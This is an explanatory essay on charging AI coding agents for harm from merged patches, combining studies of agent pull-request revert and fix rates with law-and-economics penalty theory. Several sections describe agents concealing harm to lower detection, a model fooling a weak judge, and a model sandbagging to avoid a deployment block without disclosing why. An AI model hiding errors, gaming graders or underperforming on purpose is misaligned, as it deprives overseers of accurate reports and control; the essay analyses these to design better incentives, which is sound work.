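# Charging AI agents for harm done by their accepted outputs

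## What it means to charge an agent for an accepted bad output

An AI agent is a program, today nearly always built around a large language model, that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision and delivers a piece of work. A person, a test or another program usually checks that work before anyone uses it. Charging the agent for an accepted bad output means imposing a loss on it when work that passed the check later proves wrong or harmful. The idea is old in economics and accident law, and is based on the observation that anyone who gains from an action without paying for the damage tends to do too much of it.

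Software development offers the clearest case and the best data. A coding agent receives a bug report, writes a patch and submits it to a project as a pull request, which is a proposal to change the code. Automated tests run on the patch, and a maintainer may read it. The project then either merges the patch into its code or closes the request. The agent is the *proposer*, and the tests and the maintainer are the *gate*. If the project merges the patch and three weeks later it starts to corrupt customers' invoices, the patch is an *accepted bad output*. The corrupted invoices, and the days people spend repairing them, are *downstream harm*. A *charge* is any loss imposed on the proposer because of that harm, whether in reward, budget, reputation or money.

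Software projects accept most of the code changes that AI agents propose. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests, or proposed code changes, that five commercial coding agents had opened on GitHub. Projects merged 71.48% of them, ranging from 43.04% for GitHub Copilot to 82.59% for OpenAI's Codex. Rejections often had little to do with the quality of the code. In a sample of 600 rejected requests, 228 had closed without any meaningful human involvement, 142 duplicated other work, and 133 failed because of faults in the code itself. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the share of agent pull requests merged without review fell from over 50% around May 2025 to roughly 12% by February 2026, close to the figure of about 14% for human pull requests.

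### Why a reward at acceptance is not enough

Suppose the agent earns one point for each accepted patch and nothing for a rejected one. Let *a* be the chance that the gate accepts a patch, *h* the chance that an accepted patch later does harm, and *H* the size of that harm in the same points. The expected loss to everyone else is *a* × *h* × *H*, but the agent's expected reward is *a*, whatever the values of *h* and *H*.

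Suppose an agent earns 1 point for each accepted patch, and two patches each have a 90% chance of passing. Once merged, one has a 1% chance of breaking something and the other a 20% chance, and a break does users harm equivalent to 10 points. Both patches earn the agent 0.9 points on average, but the safer one does an average of 0.09 points of harm and the riskier one 1.8, twice what the agent gains. If an extra hour of checking would make the riskier patch as safe as the other, the agent would spend that hour without earning any more points.

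"Indifferent" here means that the agent's payoff is the same for both patches, and implies nothing about its state of mind. If the agent is a model in training, the two patches reinforce the behaviour that produced them equally. A reward at acceptance does discourage errors that the tests or the reviewer would catch, but not errors they would miss.

Economists call a cost that lands on people outside a transaction an *externality*. The standard example is a factory whose smoke dirties the neighbours' laundry, because neither the factory nor its customers pay for the washing. In 1920 the English economist Arthur Pigou proposed what is now called a *Pigouvian tax*, which makes the producer pay an amount equal to the harm that one more unit of the activity does to others. A factory pays the tax and keeps producing if its goods are worth more than the damage, and otherwise cuts back or fits a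 filter.

A charge on accepted bad outputs applies the same reasoning to the proposer. If the agent loses 10 points for each break, the safer patch still yields 0.81 on average, while the riskier one yields minus 0.9. The agent does better to submit the first and to withhold or improve the second. This arithmetic assumes that somebody notices every break, traces it to the right patch and sets the right charge for it. When those assumptions fail, the size of the charge has to be calculated separately. The arithmetic also leaves out the value of a good patch to its users, which may be far more than one point, so a carelessly set charge can stop work that everybody would have wanted.

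### How often accepted work turns out to be bad

A charge for accepted bad outputs applies only to faults that gates miss. Evidence from merged code suggests that they miss a steady few per cent, although the exact figure depends heavily on what one counts.

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) has the largest set of revert figures broken down by agent. It covers 37,623 pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025. Five commercial agents opened 33,596 of them, and people opened the other 4,027 in projects that also received agent pull requests. For each merged request, Kraishan took the file it changed most and searched the next 90 days of changes to that file for a message that looked like a revert, which undoes earlier work. By this measure, the reverted share was 6.1% for Codex, 11.5% for humans and 14.5% for Cognition's Devin. Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code fell between 10.5%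 and 12.5%, too close to the human rate to tell apart.

These numbers are rough. A revert message on a busy file may refer to somebody else's change, which makes the count too high, but the count also misses bad code that a maintainer quietly rewrites without a revert message. People also choose which agent gets which job, so part of the gap between Codex and Devin may reflect the tasks. The rates also depend heavily on how reverts are measured. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million code repositories with data up to April 2026, counts single commits (saved changes) instead of pull requests. It finds a revert rate of 1.1% for Claude Code, against 1.6% for humans in the same projects, and 1.38% for OpenHands, an open-source agent, against 1.03% for humans. The human rate differs between the two studies by a factor of seven or more.

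A stricter test is whether somebody had to repair the specific thing that the patch broke. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) followed 4,505 merged agent pull requests for a full 30 days and found that 22.9% had a later bug fix that changed one of the same files. Human annotators and a language model, whose verdicts the researchers checked against human labels, then judged whether the later change corrected a fault that the merge had introduced. They confirmed this for only 4.5% of the merges. Within the same projects and period, the odds of a verified fix were 1.62 times as high for agent merges as for human ones (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

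The same agent opened 69.6% of those verified fixes, and humans opened 27.4%. If every merge earns a reward, an agent that fixes its own faulty patch earns one reward for the patch and another for the fix.

Merging is also a poor guide to quality when the patch is a bug fix. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy, 2026) examined 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents in Python projects. The researchers ran SonarQube, a tool that flags likely faults without executing the code, on each project before and after the merge. In 190 cases, about 16%, the fix introduced at least one new issue. The share ranged from 13.2% for Codex to 53.3% for Claude Code, but Claude Code's figure is based on 15 pull requests, and the differences between agents mostly disappeared once the researchers controlled for patch size. Most of the issues were maintenance problems, such as duplicated text or tangled logic.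 Only 48 were bugs, but SonarQube gave 41 of those its highest severity rating. The most common bug was a function call with the wrong number of arguments, which can crash a Python program when that line runs.

The result from Cynthia and colleagues supports the claim that passing the gate does not reliably indicate quality. It does not show that agents do worse than people, because the study had no human comparison group. A tool's warning also does not mean that the output failed in use.

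### Newer code, and the comparison with humans

The pull requests in the studies by Kraishan, Takerngsaksiri and Cynthia all come from AIDev, a public collection of agent contributions, and date from late 2024 to mid-2025. Coding agents have improved a great deal since then, but more recent code shows a similar level of repair and a kind of harm that reverts do not capture.

*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) tracked individual lines of code in 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026. Later changes altered or removed agent lines at about the same overall rate as human lines, but corrective changes affected agent lines at a 49% higher rate than human lines. Within 180 days of the merge, bug fixes had altered 4.0% of agent lines and 2.7% of human lines. Humans made more than half of the fixes to agent code, a larger share than Takerngsaksiri and colleagues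 found by counting whole pull requests, so the agent does not always do the repairs. Each extra 10 percentage points of unreviewed merges in a project went with roughly 6% more later changes to agent code relative to human code.

Inside companies, outputs face stricter checks before they are accepted, and the harm can be harder to see. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues at Google, 2026) covers 3.52 million code changes in one large company between April 2025 and April 2026, when the AI-generated share of new code rose from 29% to 69%. Developers reverted AI-generated changes about 0.9 times as often as human ones. But in C++, the compute used by functions written mostly by AI grew to 1.31 times its starting level, against 1.25 for human-written functions, and memory use grew to 1.36 times, against 1.25. Such code works, so nobody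 reverts it, and a charge tied to reverts would leave the company paying for the extra machines.

Other researchers find that agents do as well as people or better. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests with the same number of human ones, using a dataset that ran to November 2025. The agent pull requests were equally or less likely to introduce bugs, though most of the differences were not significant. *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (2026) reports potential breaking changes, which can stop other code from working, in 11.3% of agent pull requests and 21.18% of human ones.

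Some of this disagreement comes from how the studies measure. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, re-ran five published study designs on a single dataset and found that changing one methodological choice could change the result of each. For example, Xia and Miller's finding about corrective changes depended on how bug fixes were separated from other edits. Devin's code was modified sooner than human code in 15 of 22 versions of the analysis when every line was treated as independent, but in only 3 once the analysis accounted for lines in the same project tending to change together.

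The case for a charge depends on how much harm gets past the gate and who bears it, not on whether agents produce more bad code than people, which is an open question. A verified repair within a month for about one merge in twenty-two is a substantial burden on a project that merges thousands of patches, even if its human contributors do no better. Human contributors also already have some reason to care what happens after the merge. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite earlier research in which developers who cleaned up their own shortcuts said they did so mainly because they felt responsible for their code. An agent whose reward stops at the merge has no comparable reason to care unless somebody builds one in.

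### Four ways an agent can pay

It is not obvious what it means for a program to pay. "The agent" may refer to a trained model, to one run of that model on one task, to an account with a track record, or loosely to the company behind it. A charge can fall on any of these:

- A penalty in the training reward changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so it takes effect at the next training update and carries over to every later copy of the model.
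- A deduction from a running budget of computing time, tool calls or money falls at once on the run in progress, which has less left to finish its task.
- A loss of reputation falls over the following weeks or months on whatever operates under the same name, because buyers and reviewers send it less work.
- A fine or a forfeited deposit takes money from the person or company that owns the agent, once somebody has proved the harm.

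Only lost business and lost money are losses in the ordinary sense, and the agent's owner bears both, if it has an owner who can pay. If a training penalty works, it does so by making the penalised behaviour rarer, without making anyone poorer. A budget deduction matters only to the extent that the model acts to protect its budget.

The delay before a harm comes to light further limits what can be charged. An agent's pull request is often finished within minutes or hours. In the data of Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, half of the follow-up fixes that arrived within 30 days came after the first week, and Xia and Miller were still recording bug fixes six months after the merge. By then the run that wrote the patch has ended, so its budget can't be cut. A penalty can still apply to the agent's weights, its reputation or its owner's money, provided that somebody kept a record of which agent wrote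 what.

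## How large the charge should be

A charge in any of these forms affects whether an agent submits a finished patch, keeps working on it or drops it. A charge of the right size makes submitting worthwhile for the agent only when the patch's expected benefit to users exceeds its expected harm.

### The proposing threshold

Suppose the gate accepts 90% of good patches and 30% of bad ones, and the agent earns 10 points for each accepted patch. Once merged, a good patch is worth 10 points to users and a bad one is worth −40. The *detection probability*, which is the chance that somebody notices the harm and traces it to the agent, is 0.5. The example ignores the reviewer's time, so a rejected patch is worth 0.

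Let *p* be the chance that a given patch is good, and suppose the agent can estimate it accurately. A good patch brings users 0.9 × 10 = 9 points on average, because the gate wrongly rejects one in ten. A bad patch costs them 0.3 × 40 = 12. The average benefit of submitting is therefore

9*p* − 12(1 − *p*)

which is positive when *p* is above 12/21, or 0.57. The agent's reward does not enter this sum, because it only moves points from whoever pays it to the agent.

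The agent's own sum looks different. With no charge, it earns 9 points on average from submitting a good patch and 0.3 × 10 = 3 from submitting a bad one. Both numbers are positive, so it does best to submit everything, including patches that are almost certainly bad. A charge of *C* points on traced harm takes 0.3 × 0.5 × *C*, or 0.15*C*, off the average return on a bad patch. The agent's expected payoff becomes

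9*p* + (3 − 0.15*C*)(1 − *p*)

The *proposing threshold* is the value of *p* at which this payoff is zero, which is (0.15*C* − 3) / (0.15*C* + 6). The table gives the threshold for five charges. Its last column shows the average benefit to users for each patch the agent writes, submitted or not, if the patches range evenly from certainly bad to certainly good.

| Charge on traced harm | Proposing threshold | Average benefit to users per patch written |
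|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (submits everything) | −1.50 |
| 40 | 0.25 | 0.84 |
| 80 | 0.50 | 1.88 |
| 100 | 0.57 | 1.93 |
| 300 | 0.82 | 1.26 |

Charges of up to 20 change nothing, because an agent that earns 10 for an accepted bad patch and is charged 20 half the time breaks even on it. A charge of 40, equal to the harm, is still much too low. Doubling it to 80, to allow for the half of harms that nobody traces, leaves the agent's threshold for submitting a patch slightly too low. At 300, the agent withholds patches that have a four-in-five chance of being good, and users lose about a third of the benefit they could have had.

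The figures in the last column depend heavily on the mix of patches. If every patch has at least an even chance of being good, users lose only about 3% of the possible benefit when there is no charge, but still lose a third of it when the charge is 300. So the case for charging is strongest for agents that produce many poor proposals, at least before counting any effect of the charge on how carefully the agent works.

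### The general rule

The same steps work with letters in place of numbers. Let *g* and *b* be the gate's acceptance rates for good and bad outputs, *V* the value of a good output, *H* the harm from an accepted bad one, *R* the acceptance reward and *d* the detection probability. Submitting benefits users when

*g* × *p* × *V* > *b* × (1 − *p*) × *H*

and it pays the agent when

*g* × *p* × *R* > *b* × (1 − *p*) × (*d* × *C* − *R*).

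The last bracket is the agent's average loss on an accepted bad output: the expected charge minus the reward it collected. The two conditions give the same threshold if that loss is as large relative to *R* as the harm is relative to *V*. Solving for the charge gives *C* = *R* × (1 + *H*/*V*) / *d*. When the reward equals the output's value, so that *R* = *V*, this becomes

*C* = (*R* + *H*) / *d*

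or the acceptance reward plus the harm, divided by the detection probability. In the example that is (10 + 40) / 0.5 = 100. The division by *d* is the detection multiplier, here a factor of two. For every harm that somebody traces there is another that nobody does, so one charge of 100 has to cover two harms of 40 and two unearned rewards of 10.

Whoever sets the charge doesn't need to know how good the gate is. Its acceptance rates drop out of the formula because both the harm and the charge can arise only after the gate has accepted an output. If better tests cut the acceptance of bad patches from 30% to 10%, the right threshold falls from 0.57 to 0.31, and the same charge of 100 still produces it.

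Whoever sets the charge needs to know the detection probability, because an error in that estimate makes the charge wrong. If they estimate it at 0.25 when it is really 0.5, they set a charge of 200 and the threshold rises to 0.75. The probability also depends on how long the project keeps looking for harm. The timing of follow-up fixes in the data of Takerngsaksiri and colleagues suggests that a project that stopped looking after a week would miss about half of the harms it would find in a month, and would need to charge roughly twice as much for those it did catch.

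A smaller reward allows a smaller charge. If the reward for acceptance is 5 points instead of 10, a charge of 50 gives the same threshold of 0.57. But the agent then has too little reason to improve its work. Raising a patch's chance of being good from 0.6 to 0.8 benefits users by 4.2 points. The agent also gains 4.2 points with a reward of 10 and a charge of 100. It gains only 2.1 with a reward of 5 and a charge of 50, and 1.2 with a reward of 10 and no charge. If the improvement takes 3 points' worth of computing time, it is worthwhile for the agent only with the reward of 10 and the charge of 100. Setting the reward equal to the output's value gives the agent the right incentives both in deciding whether to submit and in choosing how much care to take.

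The formula gives the total the agent should lose when somebody traces a harm to it. If that total is 100 points and the agent would lose future work worth 30 anyway, a fine of 70 is enough.

### Odds and penalties in law and economics

In *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, Polinsky and Shavell (2005) trace the idea of dividing by the detection probability to the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham in 1789. They credit the economist Gary Becker with reviving the subject in 1968.

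In *Crime and Punishment* (1974, a reprint of the 1968 essay), Becker assumed that people commit an offence if it offers them more expected utility than other uses of their time. The number of offences then depends on the probability of conviction and the size of the punishment, both of which society can influence. Since police and courts cost money, Becker looked for the combination that minimises the total loss from offences, enforcement and punishment. That combination usually leaves some offences undeterred.

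In Becker's model, if catching offenders cost nothing, the right fine would equal the harm from one more offence. If catching them costs something, the fine should cover that too. In the patch example, if each successful trace takes 6 points' worth of an engineer's time, the charge should rise from 100 to 106.

Polinsky and Shavell's survey covers the case where some harmful acts go undetected. A person commits a harmful act if their gain from it exceeds the expected fine, which is the fine multiplied by the probability of having to pay it. If the fine equals the harm divided by that probability, the expected fine equals the harm, so people act only when their gain exceeds the harm.

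Their rule gives a charge of 40 / 0.5 = 80 for the patch, instead of 100, because it treats gains differently. In their model the gain is a real benefit that counts towards social welfare, such as the money a firm saves by dumping waste instead of hauling it away. The agent's reward for a bad patch is for a benefit that never arrived. The charge therefore has to cancel the reward too, which, divided by the same probability, adds 10 / 0.5 = 20.

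When society can choose the detection probability as well as the fine, a large fine with rare detection can deter as well as a small fine with frequent detection, provided people care only about the average fine. It also needs fewer inspectors. In the simplest model, Polinsky and Shavell therefore set the fine as high as the offender can pay and cut spending on detection until the expected fine is somewhat below the harm. The additional acts that go undeterred bring gains nearly equal to the harm they do, so society loses little from them and saves on enforcement. The pattern is similar in the table, where raising the charge from 80 to 100 improves the average benefit only from 1.88 to 1.93. Closing that gap would not be worth the expense if it required much more tracing.

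Courts face the same problem when they decide whether a defendant should pay more than the victim lost. Polinsky and Shavell (*Punitive Damages*, 1998) argue that, for deterrence, courts should ordinarily award these extra damages if and only if the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. For an agent, this means the multiplier should apply to harms that are slow and hard to notice, such as the gradual corruption of records. A patch that takes a website down within a minute of its release needs no multiplier, because everybody notices the outage and the latest change is the obvious cause to check.

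Evidence from courts is less encouraging. *The Social Costs of Punitive Damages Against Corporations* (1998) compared American states with and without punitive damages on accident rates, chemical spills, medical malpractice injuries and other outcomes, and found no significant deterrent effect. It also describes the awards as random, which may explain the result, because a penalty that a company cannot predict gives it little guidance on which risks to reduce. A charge that a program computes by a fixed rule and applies to thousands of patches would be far more predictable than a jury's award. Still, a multiplier that is correct in theory may not change behaviour in practice.

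The charge should also increase with the harm. Suppose half of all bad patches affect log messages and do 5 points of harm to users, while the other half affect billing and do 75. The average harm is still 40, and a flat charge of 100 still gives a threshold of 0.57 for both. But the right threshold is 0.14 for log messages and 0.71 for billing, so under the flat charge the agent withholds logging patches it should submit and submits billing patches that are too risky. Charging 30 for bad logging patches and 170 for bad billing patches corrects both errors. Polinsky and Shavell illustrate this with a polluter who does $100 of damage with each gallon dumped into a lake. If the expected fine rises from $100 for one gallon to $500 for five, the polluter has the right incentive to stop at every gallon.

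Repeated failures need no surcharge if the basic charge is already right. In the survey's example, a polluter who does $1,000 of harm and pays $1,000 for it must have gained more than that, and the same is true if they pollute again. A higher charge for repeat offenders makes sense only when the basic charge is too low, or when it is clear from the record that this offender needs more deterrence than others.

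### Every harm, or only careless harm

The charge described so far applies to every harm traced to an agent, however carefully the agent worked. Lawyers call this *strict liability*. Under the main alternative, *negligence*, injurers pay only if they took less care than a set standard required. In *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, Shavell (1980) compared the two by separating how carefully people do something from how much of it they do.

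Shavell's standard case is a driver who might hit a pedestrian. Under negligence, the driver takes due care and escapes liability. But careful driving still causes some accidents, and because the driver does not pay for them, the driver makes some trips that are not worth the risk to others. Under strict liability, drivers pay for every accident they cause, so they take the right amount of care and make only the trips that are worth the risk. This result assumes that pedestrians can do nothing to protect themselves.

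A negligence rule for coding agents might require the agent to run the full test suite and a security scan before it submits a patch. An agent that complies is never charged, so its proposing threshold drops back to zero and it submits every patch that meets the standard, however doubtful. Shavell finds that the best standard under negligence is usually stricter than the ideal level of care, partly to make up for the rule's failure to limit volume. The stricter standard matters more for software than for driving, since an agent can open pull requests far faster than a person can.

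Strict liability is also easier to administer in one respect, as Polinsky and Shavell point out, because the authority needs to know only the harm. Under a fault rule in their model, to judge whether the act was justified, the authority must also know what the injurer stood to gain.

Negligence works better than strict liability when the penalty itself destroys something useful. Fines mostly move money from one person to another, but prison takes years of the prisoner's life, and the public pays for the upkeep. If the fault standard is clear and accurately applied, people comply and nobody has to serve the sentence. Suspending a capable agent is closer to prison than to a fine, because its users lose its good patches too. This is a reason to suspend agents that skip required tests, but to charge points or money when an agent runs the tests and harm still occurs.

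### Reasons to charge less than the full amount

One reason for a lower charge is *risk aversion*, a preference for a certain loss over an uncertain one with the same average. Standard training methods maximise average reward, so this is mainly a concern for an agent's owner. A small firm may much prefer losing 50 points for every accepted bad patch to a one-in-ten chance of losing 500. According to Polinsky and Shavell, the optimal fine tends to be lower for risk-averse people, because a smaller fine already deters them and because bearing the risk itself makes them worse off. If the owner weighs a possible loss of 75 points as heavily as a risk-neutral owner weighs 100, a charge of 75 is enough for a threshold of 0.57, and 100 would be too high. The alternative is to spend more on tracing and charge less each time. Tracing every harm would allow the charge in the example to fall to 50.

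If errors in measuring harm average out to zero, the average charge is still correct, and an agent that responds to the average will choose the right threshold. The noise does hurt risk-averse owners, and the detection multiplier enlarges it. At a detection probability of 0.1, an error of 10 points in the measured harm becomes an error of 100 points in the charge. Charging an agent for an output that did no harm is a different problem, because it directly discourages good proposals.

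When the right charge is uncertain by a factor of two, whether it is better to charge too much or too little depends on the agent. If its patches range evenly from certainly bad to certainly good, it is better to charge too much. Double the right charge leaves users an average benefit of 1.59 points, and half leaves 1.33, out of a possible 1.93. It is better to charge too little if the agent already proposes mostly good work. When every patch has at least an even chance of being good, half the right charge leaves 3.75 points and double leaves 3.19, out of a possible 3.86.

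The remaining reason is that the reviewer can also prevent harm. Shavell calls accidents of this kind *bilateral*. Drivers and pedestrians, for example, can both take care, and both decide how often to be on the road. Each will choose the right amount of driving or walking only if they bear all the accident losses. No liability rule can make both bear all the losses, because it only divides the losses between them.

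Suppose the project can spend 2 points on a closer review, which cuts the chance of accepting a bad patch from 30% to 10%. For a patch with a 60% chance of being good, that prevents 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 accepted bad patches on average and saves users 3.2 points, more than the review costs. Now suppose the project itself bears the harm and pays the agent's reward, but receives the full charge. Each accepted bad patch costs it 10 points in reward and 40 in harm, and it collects the 100-point charge half the time. The project breaks even on average, so it has no reason to spend the 2 points. If somebody else pays the reward, the project gains an average of 10 points on each bad patch it accepts.

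Lowering the charge restores the reviewer's incentive but weakens the agent's. With a charge of 40, the project loses an average of 30 points for each accepted bad patch, so it gains 2.4 points by reviewing more closely, and does so. But the charge is then too small for the agent, whose threshold under the closer review is only 0.10 when it should be 0.31.

### Who should receive the money

The conflict goes away if the amount the agent pays is separate from the amount the reviewer receives. Suppose the agent pays 100 for each traced harm into a fund for testing tools or for tracing faults. The agent then has the right threshold, and the project has every reason to review carefully because it still bears the corrupted records and the repair work. Shavell notes a similar solution for drivers and pedestrians. If a tax on driving supplements the negligence rule, drivers drive the right amount,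 and pedestrians stay careful because they still bear their own losses. A penalty in the training reward already has this separation, because nobody receives the number subtracted from the score.

Compensating people in full does not make them careless if they could not have prevented the harm. Customers whose invoices a faulty patch corrupts, for example, never saw the code. Becker counts it as a main advantage of fines over prison that a fine can restore victims to where they were. In the example, 40 of the 100 points would compensate the customers for the traced harm. Most of the rest corresponds to harms that nobody traced, and it should not go to the same customers as a windfall.

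A reviewer can receive some compensation too, as long as it depends on the review. This corresponds to Shavell's rule of strict liability with a defence of *contributory negligence*, under which injurers pay unless the victim was careless. A project could recover its losses only if it had run its own tests and had a maintainer read the patch. It would then do both, but it would have no reason to limit how many patches it accepted. Anyone who receives money from a charge also gains from blaming the agent, so the recipient should not decide what caused the harm.

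### The incentive to hide harm

The main objection to charging for detected harm is that it rewards agents for avoiding detection. The formula treats the detection probability as fixed, but an agent may be able to lower it. It could suppress an error message instead of fixing the error, leave a risky change out of the pull request's description, or spread the change over many files to make a later failure hard to trace. At a charge of 100 and a detection probability of 0.5, the expected charge for an accepted bad patch is 50. If the agent can halve the probability, the expected charge falls to 25, and if it can do so without losing anything else, its threshold falls from 0.57 to 0.33.

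A higher charge makes up for harm that goes undetected, but it also gives the agent more to gain from hiding harm. Lowering the chance of detection by one percentage point saves the agent an average of 1 point per accepted bad patch when the charge is 100, and 2 points when it is 200. Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge that high sanctions may lead people to try harder to avoid detection and may make juries less willing to convict. They also cite a concern that companies may choose not to monitor their employees if discovering and reporting a violation would make the company liable. The owner of a coding agent could similarly avoid discovering harm by keeping few logs.

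*Precaution v. avoidance* argues that negligence is a better rule than strict liability when injurers can invest both in taking care and in avoiding liability. A careful injurer owes nothing under negligence even if the harm is discovered, so it gains nothing by concealing it. Under strict liability, even the most careful agent is charged if its patch happens to cause harm, so it gains by hiding the evidence. Where the agent controls the records others would need to trace a harm, this weakens the earlier argument for charging for every traced harm.

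Agents often fix their own merged patches, and a charge can discourage that too. If opening a fix counted as proof that the original patch was bad and brought a charge of 100, an agent that noticed its own mistake might be better off not fixing it.

### Lower charges for reported harm

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) answers the objection by proposing a lower penalty for people who report their own violations. Polinsky and Shavell's survey illustrates the idea with a $1,000 fine and a 10% chance of detection. A violator who stays silent pays $100 on average. If the fine for a reported violation is $99, reporting is cheaper, and deterrence hardly changes because the expected penalty falls by only $1.

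For the coding agent, the expected charge on an accepted bad patch is 50, so the charge for a reported one can be 49. The proposing threshold stays at 0.57 to two decimal places. Kaplow and Shavell identify two gains from self-reporting. The authority saves the cost of finding violations that people report, and violators face a certain penalty instead of a risky one. According to the survey, an early report can also limit the damage, as when a firm reports a toxic leak in time to contain it. That gain could be large for software, where a bad patch may corrupt more records every day until somebody removes it.

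The discount for reporting must take account of hiding. If an agent that stays silent can halve the detection probability and loses nothing by doing so, its expected charge for silence is only 25, and it will not report at a charge of 49. Cutting the charge for reported harm to 24 would bring reports but would also let the threshold fall to about 0.32. It is better to raise the charge for *unreported* harm to 200. The expected charge for silence is then 0.25 × 200 = 50 even with the best available concealment, so the agent does better to report at 49. An agent that reports is never charged the 200, but the threat of that charge has to be credible.

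All of this assumes that the agent knows it has done harm, as someone who dumps waste does. An agent that misread a specification usually does not know. The agent that wrote the patch can report only what it knew before its run ended, such as a test it skipped or a requirement it ignored. Reporting to the gate before acceptance also puts the agent's reward at risk, because a reviewer who learns of the skipped test may reject the patch.

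OpenAI has tested a form of self-reporting that removes this risk. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to produce a "confession" after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession on honesty alone, and that score never affects the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheated on a test and admits it keeps the reward for cheating and earns another for the admission.

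On tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. Most of those failures occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not recognised its mistake. This matches the limit on self-reporting described above, since confessions work better for deliberate shortcuts than for honest errors, and those errors may well cause much of the harm that accepted patches do.

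*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a coding task to explain why the researchers expected the confession to be harder to game than the answer. Suppose an honest solution has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a trick has a 50% chance. Cheating then has the higher expected reward. But once the model has cheated, it can easily show how, and if a judge will verify a true confession more than half the time, confessing has a higher expected reward than a lie with a 50% chance of success.

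An experiment with a deliberately weak judge supported this reasoning. The model had to write text with a set number of words in each sentence, and the judge counted badly. The model learned to fool the judge by writing the required number after each sentence, whatever the true count was. The same judge scored the model's confessions, yet they became more accurate over training, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures. In a later comparison of confessions before and after training, they improved on most tests but appeared to get worse on a test for *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance. In most of those cases, the model admitted that it had given wrong answers but did not say that it had done so to avoid a condition that would have blocked its deployment.

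Kaplow and Shavell set the penalty for reported harm just below the expected penalty for silence, which encourages reporting while still deterring harm. OpenAI's confessions scheme sets that penalty at zero and adds a reward, which gives the model a strong reason to report but no additional reason to behave well. OpenAI acknowledges that confessions reveal bad behaviour but do not prevent it.

Using confessions to trace harm and charge for it would give the model a reason to stay silent, unless the charge for confessed harm were lower than the charge it could expect if it didn't confess. If confessions raised the detection probability from 0.5 to 0.9, the right charge would fall from 100 to about 56, but a model that confessed would still face that charge. The evidence for honest confessions comes from training in which confessing carries no penalty. Developers can still use unpenalized confessions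 to find weak tests and estimate how much harm goes undetected, and then base the charges on evidence from other sources.

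## Charging for every submission compared with charging for later harm

A charge for harm works only if somebody notices the harm and traces it to the agent, which gives the agent a reason to hide the evidence. A project can avoid this problem by charging for submissions or limiting them. It can charge a *submission fee*, which the agent pays whether or not the gate accepts the patch. It can hold a *deposit*, which it returns if the gate accepts the patch and keeps if the gate rejects it. (A deposit that stays at risk after acceptance is a bond, and works more like a charge for harm.) Or it can set a *quota*, which limits how many patches each agent may submit in a given period.

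### Reaching the same threshold

In the patch example, the gate accepts 90% of good patches and 30% of bad ones, so a patch with a chance *p* of being good passes with probability 0.3 + 0.6*p*. At 10 points per acceptance, the agent's expected reward is 3 + 6*p*. If every submission carries a fee, the agent submits only when the expected reward exceeds it. At the best threshold for users, *p* = 0.57, the expected reward is about 6.4 points, so a fee of that size stops the same patches as a charge of 100 on traced harm.

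A deposit of 18 points has the same effect. A patch at the threshold has a 64% chance of earning 10 points and a 36% chance of losing 18, so the expected gain and loss cancel out.

A quota limits the number of patches submitted, so it can match the threshold only on average. If patches range evenly from certainly bad to certainly good, an average of three in every seven are above the 0.57 threshold. Under a quota of three in seven, the agent submits its best three from each batch, whether five are worth submitting or only one is. Users gain an average of 1.61 points per patch written, compared with 1.93 under the right fee or charge. The share of patches worth submitting varies less in larger batches, so a quota of 30 in every 70 raises the average gain to 1.89.

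| Instrument | What the project must observe | Which patches it removes | Setting in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submission fee | Each submission | Those unlikely to pass the gate | 6.4 points |
| Deposit lost on rejection | The gate's verdict | Those unlikely to pass the gate | 18 points |
| Quota | Who is submitting | Those the agent ranks lowest | 3 in every 7 |
| Charge for harm | The harm, and which patch caused it | Those likely to do harm once accepted | 100 points |

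The instruments differ in how much care they encourage. In the earlier example, raising a patch's chance of being good from 0.6 to 0.8 was worth 4.2 points both to users and to an agent facing the charge for harm. An agent that puts down a deposit gains 3.4 points from the same improvement. An agent that pays a fee gains only 1.2, the same as with no charge, because it pays the fee whether the patch is good or bad.

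### Why a fee depends on the gate

The fee separates good patches from bad only because the gate is more likely to reject bad ones. If the gate accepted everything, every patch would earn 10 points. With a fee of 6.4, the agent would make a profit of 3.6 on each patch and submit them all. With a fee above 10, it would submit nothing. No fee, whatever its size, would make the agent hold back only the bad patches. A deposit would have no effect, since the agent would always get it back. The charge of 100 on traced harm would still deter bad patches, and would raise the threshold to 0.80, which is the right level when nothing stops a bad patch.

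A fee that was right can also become wrong when the gate improves. If better tests cut the acceptance of bad patches from 30% to 10%, the right threshold falls to 0.31, but a fee of 6.4 raises the agent's threshold to 0.68. The fee should fall to about 3.5. Although a fee saves the project from having to trace each harm to an agent, the project still has to know how many bad patches get through to set the fee correctly, and it can learn this only by following patches after the merge.

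The fee is also the same however much damage a patch could do. In the earlier example, the right thresholds were 0.14 for logging patches and 0.71 for billing patches, but a flat fee sets both at 0.57. The project could charge according to the files a patch changes, at 3.9 points for logging code and 7.3 for billing code. That would correct the average error, but the project would have to guess the harm in advance.

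### The reviewer's time

A charge for harm also has a gap, because it doesn't account for the reviewer's time. Suppose each review takes time worth 1 point. A submission then benefits users only if *p* is above 0.62, but the charge of 100 leaves the agent's threshold at 0.57. Adding a submission fee of 1 point to cover the review raises the agent's threshold to 0.62.

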